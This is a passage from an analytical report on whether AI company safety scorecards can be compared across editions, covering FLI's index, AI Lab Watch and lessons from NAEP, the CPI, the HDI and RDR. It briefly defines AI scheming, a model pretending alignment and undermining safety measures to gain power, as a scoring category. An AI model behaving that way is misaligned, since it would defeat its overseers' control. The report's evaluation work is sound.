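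FLI is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade. The scorecard gives a C, but the results text gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28. The C is correct by FLI's usual rounding. If the C+ were correct, the arrow would have no change to show.

### Did the two new indicators lower the scores?

Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, which limits their effect on the comparison. A company that lost a full grade point in that domain would lose one sixth of a point (0.17) overall. This is a generous limit, since the new indicators are only two of the domain's nine. The changes for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are all smaller than 0.17, so a shift in this domain could have produced any of them. The changes for DeepSeek, xAI, Z.ai and Meta are larger.

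Most of the fall in xAI's and DeepSeek's overall scores came from domains whose indicators had not changed. xAI started with only 0.57 points in current harms, so even a zero there would have lowered its overall score by just 0.10. The domains with unchanged indicators therefore account for at least 0.42 of its 0.52-point fall. For DeepSeek, they account for at least 0.39 of 0.55 points.

The average for all eight companies also fell in three domains where FLI had kept every indicator. It fell by at least 0.24 in risk assessment, 0.13 in information sharing and 0.11 in governance. In current harms, the domain FLI had revised, it changed by between −0.10 and +0.24. New indicators therefore don't explain the overall decline. They may have hidden part of an improvement by Meta, whose score rose by 0.22 points even though reviewers marked it down over harm to children, including a jury finding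 of $375 million.

A change of reviewers could have affected scores in all six domains. Suppose every reviewer graded everything, and Hadfield-Menell and Newman gave grades a full point higher than the six reviewers who stayed. If Trager then graded like those six, every score would have fallen by 0.25 without any reviewer becoming stricter. That is more than the average fall of 0.16 across the matched panel. This example is hypothetical, and nothing published suggests that the two who left were lenient.

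A general change in strictness doesn't explain the grades well, though, because those of the three leading companies hardly changed. Grades fell mainly at companies that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about how to treat these companies under governance. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either. The grade then depends on whether a reviewer treats missing evidence as neutral or as a failing. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from a D to an F in governance, and a few reviewers taking the harsher view would be enough to cause that.

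### The survey and the biggest movers

FLI highlights Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in 2026 and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Their scores were only 0.07 points apart in Winter 2025, so they started closer together than their ranks suggest. They are also the only two companies whose participation in the survey changed. Meta answered it for the first time since at least 2024, when it had only pointed FLI to public documents. xAI had answered in all three earlier editions but did not in 2026.

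The survey matters most for subjects on which companies publish little, such as whistleblowing, external testing and companies' internal use of models. In Winter 2025, xAI had not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described in the survey who oversees the policy and how it protects confidentiality. In the 2026 findings, FLI credits Meta and Google DeepMind with sharing details of this kind, but not xAI. xAI's governance grade dropped from a D to an F, though its policy may not have changed.

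The index has an indicator for whether companies answer its questions. A company that stops answering has become less transparent, so a lower grade for information sharing is fair. A lower governance grade is harder to defend unless the company's policy got worse or reviewers had reason to doubt its earlier account of that policy.

Answering the survey does not reliably raise a company's score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started answering in Winter 2025, when their scores rose by 0.03 and 0.32 points respectively. DeepSeek has never answered, and its score rose by 0.65 in the same edition. There is also independent evidence against xAI. Reviewers criticized it for publishing no results on whether its models could automate AI research, and for reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. xAI's fall therefore probably reflects a real decline, but the size of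 that decline is uncertain. Meta's rise probably reflects a real improvement, also of uncertain size, because Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and extended its bug bounties to catastrophic risks.

DeepSeek's fall is weaker evidence because most of it reversed a rise that had come with few changes in conduct, and its 2026 score was still 0.10 above its July 2025 score.

### What FLI and the press made of the results

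The Future of Life Institute writes that holding indicators largely stable lets it track each company over time, "making both genuine progress and persistent gaps visible". This is partly right. Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 are the most comparable pair of editions, with 35 shared indicators, six shared reviewers and nearly the same survey. Persistent gaps are visible, since no company has scored above a C+ overall and none has reached a C in existential safety. Progress is harder to see, because scores moved by as much as 0.65 points between the two earlier 2025 editions even though they shared nearly all their indicators.

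The facts behind the grades are firmer evidence of change than the grades themselves, because they don't depend on who does the grading. Anthropic's governance grade rose from a B- to a B, but the firmer evidence of improvement is that it had published its whistleblowing policy by the 2026 edition, as it promised in 2025.

Press coverage has relied more on the grades within a single edition than on changes between editions. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few letter grades in the Winter 2025 edition were above a C. This was accurate, since 11 of the 48 domain grades were above a C, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with any earlier edition.

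Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) led with FLI's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This finding comes from comparing successive versions of the companies' own frameworks, so drift in the grades does not affect it. The grades would not have revealed the change, because in the safety frameworks domain Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B-, Meta rose from a D+ to a C-, OpenAI stayed at a C+, and only Google DeepMind fell.

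## What happened to AI Lab Watch's scores when its criteria were rewritten?

Zach Stein-Perlman replaced AI Lab Watch's whole scorecard between its 2024 and 2025 scores, so the percentages don't form a trend. Anthropic's score apparently fell from 48% to 27%, but the two figures are based on different criteria. The companies' rankings are easier to compare than their percentages, though only the gap between the leaders and the rest seems reliable.

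Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), Stein-Perlman wrote that the original goal had included attracting attention, but that the project was not on track to do so. A scorecard meant to attract attention would need more widely accepted criteria, a credible organization behind it and recognized experts to do the scoring. Stein-Perlman expected someone else to build one soon. FLI's AI Safety Index, which fits that description well, appeared less than eight months later.

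Stein-Perlman kept the site going anyway and announced a new version in May 2025. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) says that this version replaced the old scorecard and that Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch.

### The old and new criteria

The table pairs the 2024 categories with their nearest counterparts in 2025. The pairings are loose, especially in the row on loss of control.

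| Topic | 2024 category | 2025 category | 2025 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for danger | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | 27% |
| Loss of control | Training; scalable alignment | Scheming risk prevention | 21% |
| Safety research | Alignment program | Boosting safety research | 14% |
| Release and misuse | Deployment | Misuse prevention | 12% |
| Security | Security | Preparation for extreme security | 12% |
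| Company governance | Internal governance | None | – |

The remaining 14% of the 2025 weight went to planning (6%) and sharing information about risks (8%). A model is scheming if it pretends to be aligned and undermines safety measures to gain power.

Some of the changes answered criticism of the first version. In 2024 one reader objected that the deployment criteria required specific safeguards even for models that posed little risk, and suggested giving credit for a credible plan to add them once models became powerful. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. In the 2025 misuse category, companies get credit for preparing for the time when their models could enable catastrophic harm. This is probably a better criterion, but a company's score on it can't be compared with its old deployment score.

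The rewritten criteria no longer included internal governance as a category. By one reader's count, about 30% of that category's points had been for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticizing a company.

A copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) preserves the scores as of 13 July. The table shows the five companies that Stein-Perlman also assessed in 2024.

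| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
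| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

The scorecard also gave xAI 3% and DeepSeek 1%.

### Why Anthropic's two scores can't be subtracted

Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's 2024 score from 45% to 48% after receiving corrections from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic. This is presumably the overall score, since the note about the change doesn't name a category. If so, the score appears to have fallen 21 points, to 27% in 2025. But the corrections concerned risk assessment, and if the score covered only that category, the apparent fall is 4 points, to 44%. Neither fall measures a change in what Anthropic did.

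Risk assessment and safety research made up 41% of the total weight in 2025 but supplied about 21 of Anthropic's 27 points. More weight on those two categories would have given Anthropic a much higher score, even if the criteria had stayed the same. Stein-Perlman also intended the weights to change over time. According to AI Lab Watch, they reflected how important the criteria "currently" were for safety and how much signal they provided.

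The standard for a perfect score matters just as much. A company that matched the best performer in every 2025 category would still have scored just under 30% overall. No company scored above 12% in scheming, misuse or extreme security, and these three categories together carried 45% of the weight. If they were removed and the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Anthropic's score would rise from 27% to roughly 45%. Including or omitting a few very demanding categories can therefore change a score by almost as much as the apparent fall, although this calculation does not reconstruct the 2024 rubric.

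Extreme security is the clearest example of a demanding standard, because companies had to prepare to protect their models even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. In a 2025 post listed on Reletter's directory page for the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter, Stein-Perlman wrote that companies' published plans involved only security levels 3 to 4 out of 5 for powerful AI. A company could have improved its security since 2024 and still have scored close to zero.

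The evidence had changed too. *Questions for labs* (2024) reports that Stein-Perlman sent the companies questions shortly before the 2024 launch and got almost nothing back. One person gave a very limited reply in a personal capacity, and Stein-Perlman failed to reach Microsoft. Hatfield-Dodds's later corrections included two facts that had not been public. One was that Anthropic's commitment to test its models every three months also applied after their release. Hatfield-Dodds said the company had been acting on that basis all along, so at least part of the 3-point rise probably came from better information rather than better conduct.

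By 2025 companies had published much more about safety. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published safety frameworks following the Seoul summit of 2024, which took place three weeks after AI Lab Watch launched. Companies had also begun to publish more about their tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI Lab Watch's newsletter announced a sister site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine this material. The new documents didn't necessarily raise scores, because they gave Stein-Perlman more to criticize as well as more to credit. The 2025 scorecard linked to an article arguing that companies' test reports mostly failed to support their claims.

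Even an unchanged score is hard to interpret. In 2024, one reader was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, since it had made voluntary White House commitments to check for the relevant hazards. Microsoft scored 1% again in July 2025. Its practices may not have changed, or it may have done more but been judged against a harder standard.

### Do the rankings hold up better?

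If a standard becomes equally harder for every company, their percentages fall but their ranking stays the same. A new rubric rarely affects every company equally, though, so the ranking can change too.

In May 2024 a reader of Stein-Perlman's launch post described OpenAI and Anthropic as the site's "least-bad options". In July 2025 Anthropic ranked first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third, so Google DeepMind had replaced OpenAI in the top two.

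That switch is weak evidence about the two companies' conduct because their 2025 order depended on the weights. Google DeepMind scored 19 points higher than OpenAI on safety research and 19 points lower on sharing risk information. Moving about 10 percentage points of weight from the first category to the second would have put OpenAI narrowly ahead. Anthropic's lead depended less on the weights. Stein-Perlman would have had to move about 24 of risk assessment's 27 percentage points to planning for that shift to put Google DeepMind first.

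FLI's Summer 2025 index came out in the same month as AI Lab Watch's July scorecard, and the two had six companies in common. Both put Anthropic first and DeepSeek last, but FLI's reviewers placed OpenAI above Google DeepMind and xAI above Meta, while AI Lab Watch had both pairs the other way round. Since the two were published so close together, these differences came almost entirely from the criteria and the people applying them. A change of rubric between 2024 and 2025 could easily have had the same effect.

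The security category shows how rewriting criteria can change a ranking for good reasons. In 2024 a commenter from the Center for AI Safety wrote that the security scores seemed to be in the wrong order, because large technology companies had far more experience than startups in protecting their assets. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but found it hard to write objective criteria that would capture this from public information. In 2025 Google DeepMind scored highest in the new security category with 5%, only 2 points ahead of Anthropic. The new criteria could have produced this result even if Google DeepMind's security had not improved.

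The gap between the top three companies and the other two in the table depends much less on the category weights. Meta did not beat Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI in any 2025 category, so on the published figures no choice of weights would have put it ahead of them. Microsoft beat OpenAI only on planning, by 1% to 0%, and tied with it on scheming and extreme security. It could have overtaken OpenAI only if the other four categories had carried very little weight. Different criteria could still have changed the order. Meta would have done better on a scorecard that gave credit for releasing model weights, as the FMTI does.

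### What does 37% mean?

Stein-Perlman did not have much confidence in the numbers either, writing in the 2025 announcement "I don't feel great about the numbers" and describing the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. According to the site, the weights and many of the scores were judgment calls.

Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious presentation would omit. Someone who had helped design the site added that without the numbers, readers would have faced a huge amount of prose, and that scores helped them find the interesting material, which tended to be where scores were unusually high or low or varied most between companies.

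Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to give a score based on guesswork. Lindström also asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, but nobody in the discussion answered.

OpenAI's July score for boosting safety research was 37%, meaning that it earned 37% of the weighted credit available for the actions listed in that category. The score doesn't mean that OpenAI did 37% of the research needed, or that its models were 37% safe. Because the number has almost no meaning outside the rubric, it loses most of its meaning when the rubric changes. Lindström's objection is therefore much stronger against comparisons over time than against the designer's use of the scores as a guide to the page.

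A reader of the 2024 version hoped that people would treat AI Lab Watch only as a measure of relative responsibility, because a company could rank first and still pose an unacceptable risk.

### One page, many versions

The scores in a published edition of the FMTI or the AI Safety Index stay fixed, apart from corrections. AI Lab Watch was a live page, so Stein-Perlman could correct an error or respond to news at once, as with Anthropic's 3 extra points. When OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, broke up in 2024, a reader promptly asked whether the company's score for its alignment program would drop to zero. Readers of a yearly index would have had to wait for the next edition to see any change in the score.

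"AI Lab Watch gives Anthropic 48%" and "AI Lab Watch gives Anthropic 27%" both cite the same website, so a reader can't tell which rubric produced either score unless the writer gives a date. Even a date helps only if someone has saved a copy of the page from that time, because the website shows only the current version.

The date of a score matters even when the rubric stays the same. According to the summary on Reletter, xAI published its risk management framework and first model card only in the late summer of 2025, after it had scored 3% in July. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful", so it might not have raised the score much, but a reader who saw the 3% in September would need to know whether it took the framework into account.

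Small differences in scores may not reflect any edit. Stein-Perlman put the 2024 data in a spreadsheet at a reader's request, and some overall scores came out one point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down. An archived copy of each version, with a note of what had changed, would resolve most of these doubts.

### After the updates stopped

In 2024 Stein-Perlman planned to keep the site up to date and was looking for an institution to host it. The site remained one person's project, and updates ended in September 2025, about four months after the new scorecard appeared. In June 2026 Reletter still listed the newsletter as active and weekly, although its latest issue was nine months old. A scorecard that is no longer updated can also look current, and a reader may mistake a company's 2025 score for a judgment of its latest models.

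Stein-Perlman did not score the companies again on the 2025 criteria in 2026, which is the biggest loss for comparison. Those two sets of scores would have been far easier to compare than the 2024 and 2025 sets. The low 2025 scores for scheming and security would also have become useful, because they left plenty of room to record improvement. Someone else could still apply the criteria to newer evidence, but the scores depended so heavily on Stein-Perlman's judgment that the new scorer would first have to re-mark the 2025 evidence to check whether they both graded alike.

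FLI lost its source on safety research, and readers no longer had a second assessment of the companies. The disagreement over OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2025 was informative because two scorecards covered the same companies at nearly the same time. When FLI's grades for xAI and DeepSeek fell in 2026, AI Lab Watch had no new scores to compare them with.

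## How have older indices and tests handled changed criteria?

When the criteria behind a long-running series change, its publisher can break the series and tell readers not to compare scores from before and after the change, recalculate the earlier results under the new criteria, or run the old and new versions side by side. The Corruption Perceptions Index broke its series in 2012, the Human Development Index recalculated in 2010, and the main US test of school achievement has run two versions since the 1980s. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on disclosure much as the FMTI does, broke its series of total scores in 2020 but compared that year's results with the previous edition's on the criteria that had stayed the same.

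### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969 and reports results for groups, not individuals. Its 1986 reading scores were much lower than in 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds, but slightly higher for 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988) reported that these were apparently the first abnormal results of this kind in NAEP's 18-year history, and that an investigation into them had delayed their release by at least four months.

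In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the changes NAEP had made to the assessment itself. They could not tell from existing data how much those changes had affected scores. Students had taken the test under different conditions in 1984 and 1986, so lower scores could have come from either weaker readers or a harder test.

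In 1988, NAEP therefore gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable groups of students, a design known as a bridge study. Because the groups were alike, any large gap between their scores must have come from the tests. If the students who took the 1986 version had scored 5 points lower, for example, the new version would have accounted for 5 points of the original fall, and only the rest could reflect worse reading.

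The resulting report, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), attributed the anomaly in the 1986 reading results to the context of the questions. NAEP had reused questions from 1984 but asked them in a different context, according to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Reading had probably declined slightly at all three ages and recovered by 1988. The report conceded that these results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. The report's best-known advice is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also advised using new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

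NAEP investigated because the fall in scores was hard to believe. An equally large error that produced a plausible result might have entered the trend unnoticed. This risk is greater for AI indices because they have no long record against which a strange result would stand out. The rise in FMTI scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025, for example, were both plausible.

### Running two tests

After the 1986 results, NAEP split into two programs. As Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, the main test could change with the school curriculum, while the long-term trend test kept the same booklets and procedures. The trend test preserved a record that goes back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. According to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016), the main test's record starts only in the early 1990s.

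The trend test and the main test did not always agree. In science in 1996, boys led girls by more on the trend test. Kolen measured the gap in units of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For students in the middle of the distribution, the gap was 0.34 units among 13-year-olds on the trend test and 0.13 among eighth graders on the main test. Kolen suspected that the trend test's heavier use of multiple-choice questions partly explained the difference, but the tests differed in so many ways that the cause was hard to identify.

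Keeping a test the same also lets it go out of date. Haertel notes that NAEP's 1970 objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. Even a question that still makes sense can become easier or harder. Kolen cites one on acid rain that apparently became easier because the subject was in the news, not because students knew more science. An AI index would face this problem much sooner. The FMTI team added indicators on synthetic data after two years.

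NAEP updated the trend test in 2004. It replaced outdated questions, removed "I don't know" as an answer, and stopped using audio tapes to pace the mathematics test. It also began accommodating students with disabilities and those still learning English, which brought in students whom the old test had left out. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes the second bridge study, in which NAEP randomly assigned students to the old or new version. About 28,000 took the old version and 46,000 the new one.

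To put both versions on one scale, NAEP set aside the students who had received accommodations, made the two averages equal, and then added those students back. The new version's averages were then 2 or 3 points lower on a 500-point scale, and only the difference in 9-year-olds' reading (216 against 219) was statistically significant. These differences mainly showed how much the newly included students lowered the average. They could not show whether the new questions were harder, because making the averages equal had already removed any overall difference in difficulty.

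A better check was whether particular groups scored differently on the new version. Nine-year-old boys scored 4 points lower in both subjects, and 17-year-olds in rural schools scored 4 points lower in mathematics. NAEP found almost no other measurable differences, so it continued the trend line.

The cost of running a second test has put it at risk. NAEP postponed the trend test planned for 2016, first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly because of the budget, according to Haertel. The series has continued, though. In June 2026, Mahnken's *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* reported that the average score of 9-year-olds had risen 4 points since 2022.

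NAEP needs separate groups of students for a bridge study because taking one version of the test can affect a student's performance on the other. An AI index would have it simpler in this respect, because it can score the same companies under both rubrics. For the 2025 FMTI, this would have meant scoring 13 companies on the 91 old indicators that the team had changed or dropped, or 1,183 extra judgments for each scorer.

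Getting the evidence for both rubrics would have been harder, because a company that wrote its own report would have had to answer 191 questions instead of 100, and some had already declined to answer 100. Facts a company disclosed in reply to one list could also earn it points on the other, so its score under the old rubric might be higher than if the team had used that rubric alone.

The 1986 results also show that keeping an indicator's wording identical is not enough to make it a good anchor. NAEP had kept the questions, but the context in which they appeared affected the answers. Context should matter less for the FMTI, whose scorers judge each indicator separately, than for the AI Safety Index, where adding an indicator to a domain could change how much weight reviewers give to the others.

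### Breaking the series

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, publishes the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which combines surveys and expert assessments to score how corrupt each country's public sector appears. In 2012, it introduced a new method and changed the scale from 0–10 to 0–100. Transparency International's *Georgia 51st in 2012 Corruption Perceptions Index* (2012) warned that the new results were "in no way comparable" with those of earlier years.

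Transparency International's old scores had never been well suited to measuring change. It explained that under the new method, a country's rescaled score from each source would no longer depend on how other countries' scores had moved. The new method also used one year of data from each source, whereas the old one had included two years of business surveys, which blurred recent changes. Transparency International gave up already unreliable comparisons with earlier years so that scores from 2012 onward could be better compared with each other.

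The publisher also invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) to test the structure of the new index and how far its results depended on particular modelling choices. The JRC concluded that the index passed all its statistical checks. This kind of audit can't make scores from the old and new series comparable, but it makes it less likely that the publisher will soon have to change the method and break the series again.

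People still made comparisons despite the warning. Asia-Pacific Solidarity Network's *Indonesia's global ranking drops* (2012), a reposted news article, led with a fall in rank. It quoted someone who explained that the scores were not comparable but then said Indonesia's "30-something score" meant it remained in the same cluster of countries. Indonesia had scored 3.0 the year before. The new scale made it harder to subtract one year's score from the other's, but readers could still multiply the old score by ten. Ranks are even easier to misuse, because a rank such as 118th looks the same under any method.

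Breaking the series takes the least work for an AI index, since it needs no extra scoring. But later scores can no longer be compared with the earlier record, and how much this matters depends on how often the criteria change. An annual index that keeps its new method for ten years soon has a useful trend again. The FMTI has had only three editions. A break in 2025 leaves one pair of comparable editions, and if the next edition brought another major revision, the 2025 scores could not be compared with those of any other edition.

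### Recalculating the past

The Human Development Index (HDI), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), combines measures of health, education and income into a score from 0 to 1. According to PRB's *Human Development Report Includes New Measures of Global Inequality*, UNDP changed the education and income measures in 2010. It replaced literacy and enrollment rates with the years of schooling that adults had received and that children could expect, and it replaced gross domestic product with gross national income. It kept life expectancy as the health measure.

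UNDP also changed how it combined the three parts. The old index used the arithmetic mean, which adds the three scores and divides by three. The new one used the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. A country with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 has the same arithmetic mean, 0.53, as a country with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Their geometric means are 0.46 and 0.53. The first country scores lower under the new formula because its three scores are further apart.

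William Easterly and Laura Freschi, drawing on work by Martin Ravallion of the World Bank, argued that the new Human Development Index (HDI) formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP's research office that the formula should be judged by whether its method made sense, not by which region it favored. That is a fair defense of the formula. The dispute also shows why earlier scores need to be recalculated when a formula changes. Without recalculated scores, readers could have mistaken the effect of the new formula for a sudden collapse in African development.

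UNDP recalculated earlier years on the new basis, back to 1980. It said in its press release, reproduced in People's Health Movement's *2010 Human Development Report*, that the 2010 rankings were not directly comparable with those in earlier reports. It also began to show changes in rank over five years instead of one. Readers could therefore compare a country's position in 2005 and 2010 under the same rules, but had to take both figures from the new report.

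Each new edition can require another recalculation. UNDP scores each measure by its position between a minimum and a maximum. The 2010 maximums were the highest values any country had reached since 1980, according to a teaching handout from The English School. Under that rule, a new record in one country would slightly lower every other country's scores, including those for past years.

For their study of progress over 40 years, UNDP's researchers used a different version, a hybrid index that combined the new formula with the old indicators. Data on the old indicators went back further for many countries. Literacy, one of those indicators, was also a good measure of what countries had achieved since 1970, although it had improved so much that it no longer distinguished them well in 2010. The FMTI has the same problem, because dropping an indicator that most companies already meet makes the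 current scores more informative but removes evidence of past improvement.

Recalculation suits the HDI because it uses statistics, such as life expectancy, that do not depend on whether the index existed at the time. The FMTI's 2024 scores are based on reports that companies wrote to answer a specific list of questions. Those questions did not ask companies to name their five largest sources of licensed data, so companies had no reason to do so. Scoring the reports under the 2025 rubric would treat this missing information as if companies had withheld it. The recalculated 2024 scores would be too low, and any fall in disclosure since then would look smaller than it was.

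Scores are much easier to recalculate when only the weights have changed, because the published category scores are enough. This would work for the AI Safety Index if FLI changed how much each domain counts, but not if it changed the indicators within a domain.

### How Ranking Digital Rights compared disclosure

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores internet and telecommunications companies on their published policies affecting free expression and privacy. Its first index, in 2015, covered 16 companies. RDR changed only two of its 35 indicators in 2019 and compared that year's scores directly with those from 2018, as its *Year-on-year comparison 2019* explains. The 2020 revision was far larger and produced an index of 58 indicators.

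Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) spent more than a year revising its methodology, according to its *Summary of revisions to the final 2020 Corporate Accountability Index methodology* (2020). RDR drafted indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising with feedback from more than 90 experts, tested them, published the results, and then consulted again on the full draft.

RDR also changed some existing standards. For example, it had automatically given companies full credit for consulting outsiders if they belonged to the Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes free expression and privacy. RDR ended this because the initiative deals mainly with government demands and the indicator now covered more than that. A member could therefore have lost credit without changing its practices.

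RDR also split several indicators, describing these as structural changes that did not alter its standards. The splits could still change a company's total score, because the total is the average of its indicator scores. For example, splitting the indicator on human rights due diligence into five raised that topic's share of the total from about 3% to nearly 9% for a company to which every indicator applied.

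Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* reports that most companies' total scores fell because of the changes in method. RDR therefore also compared the two years using only the items that were unchanged. *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of the 24 companies improved on those items.

The table shows ten of those companies. The 2019 totals come from Ranking Digital Rights' *2019 RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2019) and the 2020 totals from Ranking Digital Rights' *Will we govern tech?*

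| Company | 2019 total | 2020 total | Change in total | Unchanged items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 61 | 48 | −13 | Fell |
| AT&T | 48 | 37 | −11 | Fell |
| Orange | 36 | 27 | −9 | Rose |
| Telefónica | 57 | 49 | −8 | Rose |
| Kakao | 50 | 42 | −8 | Rose |
| Apple | 46 | 43 | −3 | Rose |
| Twitter | 55 | 53 | −2 | Rose |
| Baidu | 23 | 25 | +2 | Rose |
| Mail.Ru | 21 | 27 | +6 | Rose |
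| MTN | 16 | 23 | +7 | Rose |

Five of the ten had a lower total even though they had improved on the items that stayed the same. Apple, for example, lost 3 points overall but was the second most improved digital platform on those items, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary*.

The narrower comparison also has a drawback, because it leaves out algorithms and targeted advertising, which RDR had just decided were too important to ignore. The improvement was real but covered only the older topics. Companies may have been no more open about the newer ones than before, and nobody could tell until RDR scored those topics a second time.

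Publishing two results also created confusion. Ranking Digital Rights' *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021) opened with the fall in total scores and blamed the companies' poor oversight of their advertising and algorithms. It said that the new indicators had lowered scores by five points on average, but omitted that Microsoft and Facebook had improved on the unchanged ones. Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* says that Google made "marginal progress overall", although its score on the unchanged items fell.

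RDR benefited most from keeping its 2020 indicators for the next two rankings, so for 2022 it only had to correct for services it had added or removed. RDR's *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?* reports that 13 of 14 platforms improved and Google declined. Part of Google's decline came from a blog post about encryption that had become too old to count under RDR's standards, so Google's score on that item could fall even if its encryption stayed the same.

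In 2025 RDR also re-evaluated a few of its 2022 scores because it had refined its research criteria. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* states that these corrections do not reflect changes in company policy. With the corrections, ten of 13 platforms had improved, and X, formerly Twitter, had lost 14.62 points. That fall is much easier to interpret than Google's 13-point fall in 2020 because RDR could link it to specific changes, such as X no longer disclosing who oversees human rights at the company.

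RDR's approach depends on three features that the AI indices only partly share. RDR publishes scores for individual items, it left many of those items unchanged between editions, and it gives credit only for public documents. Companies can comment on their draft results, but a comment changes a score only if it points to something already public. RDR's scores therefore depend less on a company's willingness to cooperate than the FMTI's do.

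The FMTI has item scores but kept too few of its indicators in 2025. The AI Safety Index kept all of its indicators in 2026 but has no item scores.

### Choosing between the three

The options differ in how long they remain available. A publisher can declare a break at any time, but it can recalculate only if it has kept the old evidence in enough detail. NAEP could run its bridge study two years late because it still had the 1984 test and could find new 9-year-olds. The publisher of an AI index can reuse an old rubric, but it can't ask a company what it would have disclosed in 2024. The FMTI team could still score current models under the 2024 rubric, but new models and two years of changes in company policy would affect the results.

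Scoring with both the old and new rubrics best shows how the new rubric changed scores, while recalculating earlier scores can show how the past looks by today's standards. Declaring a break in the series does neither, but it avoids a false answer when the evidence is too poor to support a comparison.

A publisher can combine approaches, as UNDP did when it warned against comparing old rankings and supplied recalculated values to use instead. For a small AI index, the most practical combination may be to declare a break in the total score and compare individual items where the evidence allows. Wan and colleagues did part of this by listing facts that companies had disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025.

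## Which calculations can link scores from two different rubrics?

Rescoring, anchor scores and chain-linking can all help compare editions of an AI index after its rubric changes. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, needs far more companies than any of these indices covers. None of the four methods corrects for a change in reporting method unless someone also matches the evidence behind the two editions.

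Even a good link between two rubrics may show only that two scores are equally hard to reach. Equating often uses the same calculations, but Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, define it as finding scores on two tests that people can treat as interchangeable. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker, in *Evaluating Common Item Blocks*, call equating the strongest type of linking because it connects two forms of the same exam. The FMTI's 2024 and 2025 rubrics share only nine indicators, so they are closer to two different exams than to two forms of one. A calculation might therefore show that 58 on the old rubric was as hard to reach as 50 on the new one, but not that companies with those scores had disclosed the same things.

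### Four invented companies

Suppose an index scores four companies, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, on ten yes-or-no indicators in year 1. Before year 2 it replaces six of the indicators and leaves four unchanged. The table shows what each company would score in each year under each rubric.

| Company | Year 1, old rubric | Year 1, new rubric | Year 2, old rubric | Year 2, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
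| Ash | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Birch | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cedar | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Elm | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 6.00 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 4.50 |

The index publishes only the first and last columns of scores, so readers see the average fall from 6.00 to 4.50. The two middle columns require extra scoring. The next table adds up the same points across the four companies and breaks them down by type of indicator.

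| Indicators | Points in year 1 | Points in year 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four anchors | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| Six dropped | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Six new | 8 | 10 | 24 |

### Rescoring

Let R₁ and R₂ be the old and new rubrics, and P₁ and P₂ the companies' practices in years 1 and 2. R₂(P₁) is then the score for year 1 practice under the new rubric. With that one extra score, the published change splits into two parts:

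R₂(P₂) − R₁(P₁) = [R₂(P₂) − R₂(P₁)] + [R₂(P₁) − R₁(P₁)]

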